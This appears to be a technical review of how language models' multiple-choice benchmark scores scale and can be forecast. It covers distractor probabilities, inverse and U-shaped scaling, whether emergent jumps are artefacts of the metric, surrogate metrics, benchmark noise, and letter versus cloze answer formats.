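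Accuracy improved because the probabilities of the right and wrong options gradually diverged. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses diverged at a certain scale on three BIG-Bench classification tasks they considered emergent, and that performance rose substantially over the same range. One of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

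A model that improves at predicting text in general will raise the log-probability of the correct answer on most questions, along with those of the distractors. The close relation to compute in the 90% figure therefore partly reflects growth in the options' total probability, which cancels out of the correct-choice probability. The lower correlations for the correct-choice probability suggest that the model's preference among the options improves much less steadily than its ability to predict text in general. They don't show that the model's knowledge improved steadily and the scoring hid it.

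The probabilities of right and wrong options are also only loosely related. For a given raw probability of the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference in a distractor's probability changes its log-score by 4.6, which is enough to reverse most answers. However, part of this spread reflects differences between questions, since one question may have three absurd distractors and another a very tempting one. A forecaster can allow for that by following each question separately, but this approach would fail when a question departs from its own earlier trend. The overall spread doesn't show how often that happens.

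### A trend for each distractor

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a scaling trend to every wrong option of every question. A forecaster would extend these trends, along with the correct option's, to a larger model and predict a right answer wherever the correct option ranks highest. With four options per question, this takes about 4,700 curves for ARC's harder set and more than 56,000 for MMLU.

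Each curve would be fitted to few points. Suppose seven models are spaced evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, and each option's log-probability follows a straight line in log-compute with independent errors of about 0.3. At ten times the compute of the largest model, the standard error is about 0.36 for each extended line and about 0.51 for the difference between two lines. If the true margin there is 0.3, the forecast margin will have the wrong sign about 28% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent. A model that is unusually good or bad at a question's subject may give all the options higher or lower probabilities. Such shared errors cancel in the margin, so it may be better to fit a trend to the margin than to each option.

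The idea also requires each distractor to attract models systematically, and some evidence suggests that it does. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark built from finance examinations, examined 369 hard questions that at least one model in a fixed panel had got wrong. On the median question, the most popular distractor received 92% of the wrong answers, compared with about 60% expected if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On 148 of the questions, every model that answered wrongly chose the same distractor.

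The pull of wrong options also seems to change regularly with scale. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models give to wrong options with the wrong options that students choose. The correlation generally rose with model size, most clearly among Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A forecaster might therefore use students' answers to guess which distractors will gain probability as models grow. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly different kinds of context sway a model's predictions. In the Pythia family, the influence of counterfactual statements shrank with model size along an almost exact power law (R² = 0.998), while the influence of random context grew. The result shows that the influence of misleading text can follow a smooth trend, although the contexts tested were not answer options.

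Later forecasting methods work differently. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) combines the losses on right and wrong options into one average for each benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy from earlier accuracies and the losses on individual tokens. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives small models hints so that they score above zero on hard problems, and grades answers that the models write themselves. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the proposal. It fits a law to the relative ordering of correct and incorrect tokens as models grow, but that law describes next-token prediction in general. None of these four methods fits a separate trend to each distractor of a question.

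### Distractors that gain with scale

Larger models favor some distractors more than smaller models do. Researchers noticed this early with popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model learns by imitating what people write. It describes them as unlikely to disappear through scaling alone. A larger model reproduces its training text more faithfully, including the mistakes.

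In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, invited people to submit tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports evidence of such declines on 11 datasets and suggests four causes. One is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one and that models may do instead. Another is a set of solved examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

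The contest's hindsight neglect task, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, is a case of misleading examples. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision, given its expected value. In an invented example, a player takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 5, and wins. The correct answer is "no", because the bet loses 89.50 dollars on average. But in every solved example in the prompt, players with good bets won and players with bad bets lost, so judging the bet by its outcome also gives the right answer. A model that picks up this simpler rule will answer "yes" to the invented example. Larger models made this kind of mistake more often, so accuracy fell as model size increased.

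The trend later reversed. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) notes that GPT-4 did better on hindsight neglect than the decline among earlier models suggested. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already tested larger models and found that accuracy fell and then rose on six of the contest's eleven tasks. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the curves for all the inverse-scaling tasks U-shaped or flat. A forecaster who extended the early decline would have predicted the wrong direction, and extending a straight-line trend for a distractor could lead to the same error.

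Accuracy rarely falls steadily with scale across a whole test. When Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they listed only five on which larger models did worse. They classed TruthfulQA as a task on which models beat chance but performance was unrelated to scale. Declines on individual questions are more common. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The gap was large, at 1.34 standard deviations, but selecting problems because larger models fail them makes a large gap likely. The declines may also be due more to how larger models write out their answers than to distractors, since limiting answer length produced the reversal in the paper's title.

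### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A benchmark's total accuracy can stay flat when accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that this explains the long flat stretch before accuracy rises sharply. They tested 56 models from 19 families, including Pythia, Llama, Qwen and OPT, on MMLU and on five BIG-Bench tasks where accuracy appears to rise suddenly.

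For each question they compute

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the correct-choice probability. The score is 0 when the model puts all its probability on the correct option, −0.56 when it divides its probability evenly among four options, and −1 when it gives the correct option nothing. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it doesn't depend on how the rest is split among the distractors.

The emergence threshold is chosen as the point where accuracy starts to climb sharply, which is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU. Each question's difficulty is measured by its average score over all the models below the threshold. The questions are then sorted by difficulty and divided into groups of equal size, ten in the most detailed analysis.

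As compute increased, scores in the easiest groups rose, fell, and then rose again from around the threshold. Scores in the hardest groups fell first and recovered later. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out below the threshold, and performance on the whole test rose sharply once both sets of groups were improving. The timing was less consistent on analogical similarity, a BIG-Bench task, where the easiest group's score had not started rising again by the threshold, while the scores of the next two groups had done so well before it.

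To explain the hard questions, Wu and Lo point to distractor tasks. One contest dataset, NeQA, adds a negation to questions from OpenBookQA, and accuracy at first falls below chance because models answer the question without the negation. Wu and Lo see the same error in an MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But ignoring the negation doesn't explain why they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

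Wu and Lo compare their results on the easy questions to deep double descent, in which a neural network's error falls as the network grows, rises when it starts to fit the noise in its data, and then falls again. They do not test this explanation separately.

There is a simpler possibility for at least part of the pattern, since Wu and Lo sort the questions by the scores of the same small models whose trends they then plot. Imagine three models of increasing size that know none of the answers. The smallest and the largest divide their probability evenly, while the middle one gives 0.6 to an arbitrary option on each question. Sorting the questions by average score puts those where the middle model guessed right into the easy group:

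| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (lucky guess) | −0.56 | −0.16 | −0.56 |
| Hard questions (unlucky guess) | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| All questions | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.56 |

The easy group rises and falls, the hard group does the opposite, and the total barely changes. These shifts come only from a change in how unevenly the models spread their probability, not from any learning.

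Wu and Lo's own examples fit this account. They list the option probabilities of three Pythia models for six easy and six hard MMLU questions. On each of the twelve, the model with 160 million parameters assigns one option a probability between 0.43 and 0.82. The model with 1 billion parameters spreads its probability almost evenly and never assigns an option more than 0.37. On "Which of these is made from cacao seeds?", the probability of "chocolate" is 0.71 for the smaller model and 0.32 for the larger one. This difference seems unlikely to mean that the larger model encodes less information about chocolate. Wu and Lo picked these questions to illustrate the two patterns, though, so the questions may not be typical.

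Chance selection can't fully explain these results. When Wu and Lo sorted the questions by accuracy instead, accuracy on the hardest groups in MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA (a reading test in Persian) stayed near zero, well below the level expected from guessing. If 20 models guessed independently, all of them would miss a four-option question only about 0.3% of the time, so near-zero accuracy on a tenth of MMLU means that small models tend to make the same mistakes. They may choose the same distractors, as the models in FinExam-10K did, or merely favor certain answer letters. The U-shape was no longer clear in this analysis, because accuracy doesn't change when a model's confidence shifts but its answer stays wrong.

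In another check, they replaced the correct-choice probability with the raw correct-answer probability, and no group got worse with scale on arithmetic or Persian-QA. The correct answers on the hard questions had not become less probable as the models grew. This suggests that their correct-choice probability fell because the distractors gained more probability than the correct answers did.

### A forecast from the two groups

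Wu and Lo turn the opposite trends into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the threshold and works as follows:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in log-compute to the scores of the easy group and a second-degree one to those of the hard group.
3. Extend both curves beyond the threshold and average them to get a forecast for the whole test.
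4. Convert this score into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise in accuracy, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to the accuracy of the same small models did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve came fairly close but missed the acceleration.

This is a backtest in that the fitted curves never use the larger models' scores. But Wu and Lo needed those models' accuracy to locate the threshold, which determines where the fitting data end. A forecaster who has only small models doesn't know whether the rise will begin just beyond them, a hundred times further on, or not at all.

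The choice of curve also determines much of the prediction. A second-degree polynomial that falls and levels off must then rise at an increasing rate, so the method predicts a take-off from scores that follow this pattern, whether or not one is coming. For instance, if a hard group scores −0.60, −0.70 and −0.70 at three compute levels a factor of ten apart, the curve through these points gives −0.60, −0.40 and −0.10 at the next three levels and +0.30 at the one after that, although no score can exceed 0.

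Wu and Lo's robustness checks show that the forecasts depend heavily on such choices. Seventh-degree curves for the easy group and fourth- or sixth-degree curves for the hard group forecast poorly. On MMLU, the fifth-degree curve failed when they moved the cut-off from 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They also tried using only the hard group's curve, shifted to match the average score at the cut-off. This forecast better than the S-shaped curve on MMLU and Persian-QA but worse on arithmetic.

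The opposite trends don't appear on every benchmark. Accuracy improves steadily on ARC, HellaSwag and a BIG-Bench task about understanding stories, and Wu and Lo found that most difficulty groups on these tests improved with scale. The easiest and hardest groups stayed flat on ARC and HellaSwag. Wu and Lo suggest that models learn the questions in these tests gradually and don't lose what they have learned. On ARC's harder set, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correct-choice probability followed compute closely on only about 40% of questions. Results on single questions can therefore be erratic even on a test whose difficulty groups show no reversal.

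## Do smoother metrics restore predictability?

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right, so the underlying probabilities can change without affecting it. Researchers therefore often track a smoother surrogate metric computed from the same probabilities. A surrogate is useful for forecasting if it changes steadily while accuracy remains at chance, and if those changes help predict later accuracy. The four common surrogates differ a good deal in both respects.

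### Four surrogates

| Surrogate | What it measures | Depends on distractors? | While accuracy is at chance | What it leaves open about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw correct-answer probability | Probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write | No | Usually rises as the model gets better at predicting text | Whether some distractor is more probable |
| Benchmark loss | Negative log-probability of the correct answer's text, usually per byte | No | Usually falls, for the same reason | Whether some distractor is more probable |
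| Correct-choice probability | The correct option's share of the listed options' probability | Yes, on their total | Averages 1/K if the model can't tell the K options apart | Whether one distractor holds most of the remainder |
| Brier score | Squared gaps between the options' shares and the truth | Yes, on each one's share | Can improve merely because the model becomes less confident | Whether a change comes from better answers or from more cautious ones |

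Raw probability and benchmark loss both come from the probability of the correct answer, but they average it in different ways and so can rank models differently. Suppose that, on two questions, model X gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, and model Y gives them 0.5 and 0.01. X has the higher average probability (0.30 against 0.26), but Y has the lower average loss (2.6 against 3.7). The average probability depends most on questions where the model is fairly sure of the correct answer, while the average loss depends most on questions where it gives the correct answer a very low probability. Questions where the model's choice is about to change between right and wrong may belong to neither group.

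Both scores can also improve without any gain in knowledge, for example when a model learns to reply with a letter but still guesses which one.

Correct-choice probability doesn't have this problem. If a model's probabilities are unrelated to which option is correct, the correct option's average share is 1/K, however unevenly the model divides its probability. The average can start to rise before accuracy does. For example, if the correct option's share on a four-option question goes from 0.10 to 0.20, the average rises but the model's answer is still wrong.

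The Brier score behaves differently during guessing. On a four-option question it equals 1 − 2p plus the sum of the squared shares of all four options, where p is the correct-choice probability. Since a guesser's p averages 0.25,

guesser's average Brier score = 0.5 + average sum of squared shares

On four-option questions, a guesser that always puts all its probability on one option has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives its favourite option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each scores 1.02, and one that divides its probability evenly scores 0.75. The Brier score can therefore halve while the model learns nothing about the questions. However, a model that scores worse than 0.75 isn't necessarily guessing. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right half the time scores 1.0.

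### Jumps that vanish under a smoother metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from researchers' choice of metric. They use "emergent ability" to mean a change with scale that is both sharp and unpredictable.

The paper's simplest case is a task whose answer has several tokens, all of which must be right. Suppose three models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, independently of the other tokens. On five-token answers, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden improvement, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the paper attributes the apparent jump to a threshold, where a small change in probability can turn a wrong answer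 into a right one. Its illustration uses two options, so it leaves out how probability is divided among several distractors.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that sudden jumps in performance can result from the choice of metric. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When whole answers were marked right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that would have to be changed, added or removed. Additional test questions showed that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

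Adding questions does less to reveal slight skill on a multiple-choice test than on an addition test. Guessing almost never produces the right four-digit sum, so an accuracy of 0.5% is clear evidence of some skill, and 1,000 questions are usually enough to detect it. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25% on average. A score of 25.5% is two standard errors above chance only if the test has about 30,000 questions, more than twice as many as MMLU.

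Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo take their multiple-choice evidence from BIG-Bench. They screened its published results with an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's performance by the typical change in performance between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice answers and exact matching of written ones. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks report each metric, because a metric that most tasks use will also account for most of the jumps. However, BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the researchers take the absence of jumps under the other metrics as support for their argument.

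They then rescored LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. On tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, its Brier score improved without a jump. They also deliberately created a jump in the results of a set of small image models, which had improved smoothly, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its squared error fell below a cut-off.

They conclude only that some reported abilities appear to be artefacts of the analysis, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes even the claim that the jumps they examined have disappeared. It still reports discontinuities on tasks including modular arithmetic, the periodic table and French–English translation. It also questions the screening criterion, which requires the range of scores to be 100 times the median step between model sizes. If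 accuracy stayed near 25%, moving by about one point between most model sizes, and then jumped to 75%, the ratio would be only about 50.

### A threshold that remains

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models shared the same training mixture, tokeniser and basic architecture, so their losses are comparable.

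Models with the same loss performed about equally well on the twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the reading test RACE, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two versions of a math word problem test, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on HellaSwag and −0.80 on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder than RACE, which has a similar prompt, but they don't test this explanation separately.

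Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether right-or-wrong marking had caused the thresholds. The probability that models gave the correct choice began to improve only when the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but from values worse than 0.75, the score for guessing evenly among four choices, so they dismiss the early improvement as no better than guessing. The Brier score alone doesn't justify this, because a model that knows something but is overconfident can also score above 0.75. However, accuracy and correct-choice probability stayed flat over the same range, which supports their interpretation because both would stay flat if the models were only becoming less confident in their guesses.

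Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the LaMDA result, which covers four tasks. They suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four, and 0.16 on the task with five. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models approaching the score for equal probabilities, and only the largest model would have learned something about the tasks.

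Xia and colleagues found that the probability of correct options improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues also object that this measure can't show whether a model distinguishes correct options from incorrect ones, since both become more probable together. Their objection applies equally to benchmark loss.

The results don't rule out hidden progress below the threshold. A flat average can conceal change, as Wu and Lo's opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions show. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss falls below 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that several continuous measures change abruptly at the same time, and that this points to a genuine reorganisation inside the model. But its measures include word length and vocabulary,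 which could change abruptly without an abrupt change in benchmark scores.

### Smooth curves can be hard to extend

Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that a curve can look smooth under a different metric, but this only partly addresses that conclusion, because a smooth curve may be just as hard to extrapolate.

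Suppose a model's average correct-choice probability on a four-option test follows

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−2(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and m is the midpoint of the rise. This curve has no corner or jump anywhere. Compare a midpoint of 25 with a midpoint of 27:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Midpoint at 10^25 | Midpoint at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
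| 10^22 | 0.252 | 0.250 |
| 10^25 | 0.625 | 0.263 |

Up to 10^22 FLOP, the curves differ by at most 0.002. If the correct option's share has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, its average over ARC's 1,172 harder questions has a standard error of about 0.006, three times that difference. So even with a continuous metric and a perfectly smooth function, a forecaster couldn't tell whether the model at 10^25 FLOP would be halfway up the rise or barely above chance.

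A sharp curve can be easy to forecast. In the example with five-token answers, the share of fully correct answers is the probability of getting each token right, raised to the fifth power. A forecaster who can extend the per-token probability can therefore calculate when accuracy will rise sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call the changes under smoother metrics predictable, but they rescored existing outputs and didn't test whether a curve fitted to smaller models could predict a larger one's results. They advise forecasters that continuous metrics are "probably better" and that anyone who prefers accuracy may need a lot of test data. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that scores lose their close relation to compute once distractors enter the calculation, and that using the Brier score doesn't restore it.

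Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on MMLU, so anyone who had only those models would have had no upward trend in accuracy to extend. Their loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text. Du and colleagues conclude that extending the trend of models with higher loss can't predict every ability, and they caution that larger models won't necessarily bring new tipping points.

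### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often only need to know which of several candidate training texts will produce the best large model. A surrogate may help with that even if it can't be extrapolated to a precise score. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested this by training the large models as well as the small ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 training texts, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, using 100 tokens per parameter. They evaluated the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and both sets of ARC.

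They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of the 300 possible pairs of training texts for which the small models' results correctly predicted which text would give 1-billion-parameter models the higher average accuracy. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Ranking the texts by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters got about 80% right, using roughly 2% of the large models' compute. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes achieved higher decision accuracy for the same compute.

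The compute needed for useful rankings varied widely across benchmarks. On ARC's easy set, small models gave useful rankings with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the target models themselves gave rankings that were better than trivial. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, decision accuracy stayed flat until compute passed a certain level and then improved.

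Magnusson and colleagues then ranked the small models by continuous metrics while keeping the large models' accuracy as the target. At small scales, these metrics did at least as well as accuracy. With them, more than 80% of decisions were correct on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests using 0.01% of the target compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on 1 billion tokens.

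On five benchmarks, small models ranked the training texts better by the raw probability of the correct answer, or by the total probability of all the options, than by accuracy itself. These two surrogates also did better than correct-choice probability and the average gap between the correct option and the strongest distractor, which are more closely related to accuracy. The total treats right and wrong options alike, so it doesn't measure whether a model answers any question correctly. It can still rank training texts if those that make a benchmark's subject matter more familiar to small models also tend to make large models more accurate. That relation held among these 25 texts, but it might not hold if a developer chose a text because it raised the options' probabilities, for example one with many added pages in the style of the benchmark.

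Decision accuracy also counts every pair equally, even though picking the worse of two nearly equivalent texts does a developer little harm. Such pairs are the hardest to rank correctly. For some texts, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so even the average of three runs doesn't always identify the better text. All the evaluations used the cloze format, and the largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well surrogates work in the letter format or for much larger models.

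### Separating models from noise

Why does one benchmark or metric give better rankings than another? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trace much of the difference to two quantities:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute
- noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

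Suppose 25 models average 33% on a test, with scores ranging from 30% to 36%, and each model's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points near the end of training. The signal is the range divided by the mean, or 0.18, and the noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.018. The ratio of signal to noise is 10. The mean cancels out of this ratio, so it can be used to compare metrics with different units, such as accuracy and loss.

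Checkpoint noise can be large compared with the differences that developers care about. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC's harder set ranged over 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models of this size, varying the random starting values in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also had scores that varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so a developer can estimate the noise from a single run.

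In the DataDecide models, the ratio of signal to noise correlated well with decision accuracy across benchmarks (R = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone did. HellaSwag has little noise, but the models' scores are close together. Their scores on ARC-Challenge are further apart but also noisier.

"Signal and Noise" proposes three remedies for benchmark noise, one of which is to switch from accuracy to a smoother metric. It reports that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, gives more reliable comparisons and lower forecasting error than accuracy does. The other two remedies keep the original metric but average the scores of several late checkpoints or drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Dropping them improved results even when fewer than half the questions remained.

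A metric with a high ratio separates models consistently, but the models may differ in something other than what they know. Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy applies the same metric to both the small and the large models, so a metric can do well just by ranking models the same way at both sizes. Magnusson and colleagues' design is stricter because it always checks the surrogate against the large models' accuracy.

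Noise limits the accuracy of forecasts as well as rankings. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tests, the error tended to be larger on tests where the model's score varied more between checkpoints (R = 0.65). On MMLU, SocialIQA (a test about everyday social situations) and two other tests, the relative errors were all around 2% to 3%, although the noise differed. If a model's score varies by about that much from one checkpoint to the next, such a small error may be partly luck.

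In 2026, Truong and colleagues returned to the DataDecide models, using 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. They extrapolated from smaller models to the 1-billion-parameter size and compared forecasts based on accuracy with forecasts based on the length-corrected probability of the correct answer. On MMLU and both ARC sets, the probability-based methods chose between training texts better than the accuracy-based ones. On four other benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, the best method combined these probabilities with a separate difficulty for each question, even though it estimated a new model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark.

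With that method, Truong and colleagues found no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. They attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of estimated difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC's harder set. They also describe HellaSwag as extremely noisy, but Heineman and colleagues found that it has low noise and a weak signal. Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of decisions right on HellaSwag with continuous metrics. Their results may differ from Truong and colleagues' because they ranked small models at a single size, while Truong and colleagues fitted curves across sizes and extrapolated from them.

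### Why a good ranking is not a forecast

To rank training texts, a surrogate only has to put them in the right order. In this invented example, a developer measures the raw correct-answer probability of three small models, each trained on a different text. The last two columns show two possible outcomes for the large models:

| Training text | Raw probability, small model | Large model's accuracy, outcome 1 | Large model's accuracy, outcome 2 |
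|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 46% | 61% |
| B | 0.017 | 43% | 52% |
| C | 0.014 | 41% | 35% |

The developer chooses text A and is right in both cases, so decision accuracy is 100%. But the developer still can't tell from the small models' probabilities whether the large model will score 46% or 61%. To forecast the score, the developer needs a formula that converts the surrogate into accuracy and still holds at the larger scale, where the distractors' probabilities will also have changed.

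Surrogate metrics such as benchmark loss are most useful for ranking models when accuracy is stuck at chance, because they still change. But small models are a poor basis for a formula that converts these metrics into accuracy. If small models all score about 25% while their benchmark losses range from 1.2 to 0.9, a line fitted to those points is flat. It also predicts 25% accuracy at a loss of 0.7, although accuracy might begin to climb at 0.85. To fit the formula, a forecaster needs some models that score clearly above chance.

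Errors also affect predicting scores and choosing between training texts differently. A forecaster who underestimates every large model's accuracy by ten points gets all the scores badly wrong but still ranks the models correctly. If the errors are instead independent, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the better of two training texts leads by 1 point, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The forecaster then picks the wrong text about 36% of the time, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss, even though many people would consider a 2-point error good for a benchmark forecast.

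## When models begin to follow the answer format

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test with lettered answers may know none of the answers, or it may know many of them but be unable to match them to their letters. In the second case, accuracy can rise steeply once the model learns to use the letters, even if its knowledge of the subject grows slowly throughout.

To answer a question about the Earth's core with a letter, a model has to favour an option, such as "iron", and then give the most probability to the letter beside that option in the prompt. The ability to do the second step is called symbol binding, a term that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) credits to Robinson and Wingate (2023). Training on more text about the Earth's core doesn't improve symbol binding, because the letter beside the correct option changes from question to question.

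A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let k be the share of questions on which the model favours the right option, and b the share on which it can bind options to letters. If the two are independent and the model guesses whenever binding fails, then with K options

letter accuracy = b × k + (1 − b) × 1/K

If k grows from 0.50 to 0.55 between two models on a four-option test while b goes from 0 to 1, accuracy rises from 25% to 55%, but only 5 of those 30 points come from better knowledge. At b = 0.1, a 10-point gain in k adds only one point to the score, so small models' letter scores contain very little information about what they know.

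### Fifteen models in both formats

Gu and colleagues ran all 15 of their base models in both formats on ten tests. These are the scores on ARC's harder set and on MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, cloze | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
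| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 28.1 | 45.3 | 29.0 | 40.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| MPT-7b | 27.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
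| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

The first eight models score close to chance with letters on both tests and clearly above it in the cloze format. The gap is widest on ARC's easy set, where Falcon-7B scores 80.6% in the cloze format and 25.3% with letters. Ranking the right answer first on four out of five questions requires some knowledge of school science, so Falcon-7B's low score with letters must be due to the format.

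This may partly explain the flat stretch in MMLU scores that Wei and colleagues classed as emergence. Gu and colleagues note that evaluators almost always run MMLU with letters. A plot of those scores would show no difference in knowledge among the first eight models in the table, although their cloze scores range from 31% to 42%. The results from these 15 models cannot show how much of the flat stretch in GPT-3 or Gopher had the same cause.

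Stronger models score higher with letters than in the cloze format. On ARC-Challenge, letters add 11 points to Llama2-13B's score and 25 points to Llama3-70B's, which gets 6.3% of the questions wrong with letters and 31% in the cloze format. Binding alone can't explain the gap, since it only converts a choice into a letter. But the letter format also lets the model compare the options by showing them together, and a letter's probability doesn't depend on how long or unusual the answer's wording is.

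On HellaSwag, models never score higher with letters than with the cloze format. Llama3-8B scores 63.8% with letters and 81.8% with the cloze format, and even Llama3-70B scores about the same with both (89.1% and 89.5%). Gu and colleagues connect this with the test itself, whose cloze version is ordinary text continuation. The better format for a model can therefore depend on the test. Llama2-7B does slightly better with letters on MMLU but worse with them on the other nine tests.

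A model's size is a poor guide to whether it can answer with letters. According to the paper on model ladders, this takes several billion parameters, but StableLM2-1.6B can do it and Falcon-7B can't. The clearest example is the original OLMo-7B and its successor, OLMo-7B-0424, both with 7 billion parameters. The newer model's MMLU score was 2 points higher in the cloze format and 26 points higher with letters. The Allen Institute announced it as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. The cloze scores suggest that much of that gain came from handling the format, though many readers will have taken it to mean that the model knew far more. Several things changed between the two models, including the training text, and the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

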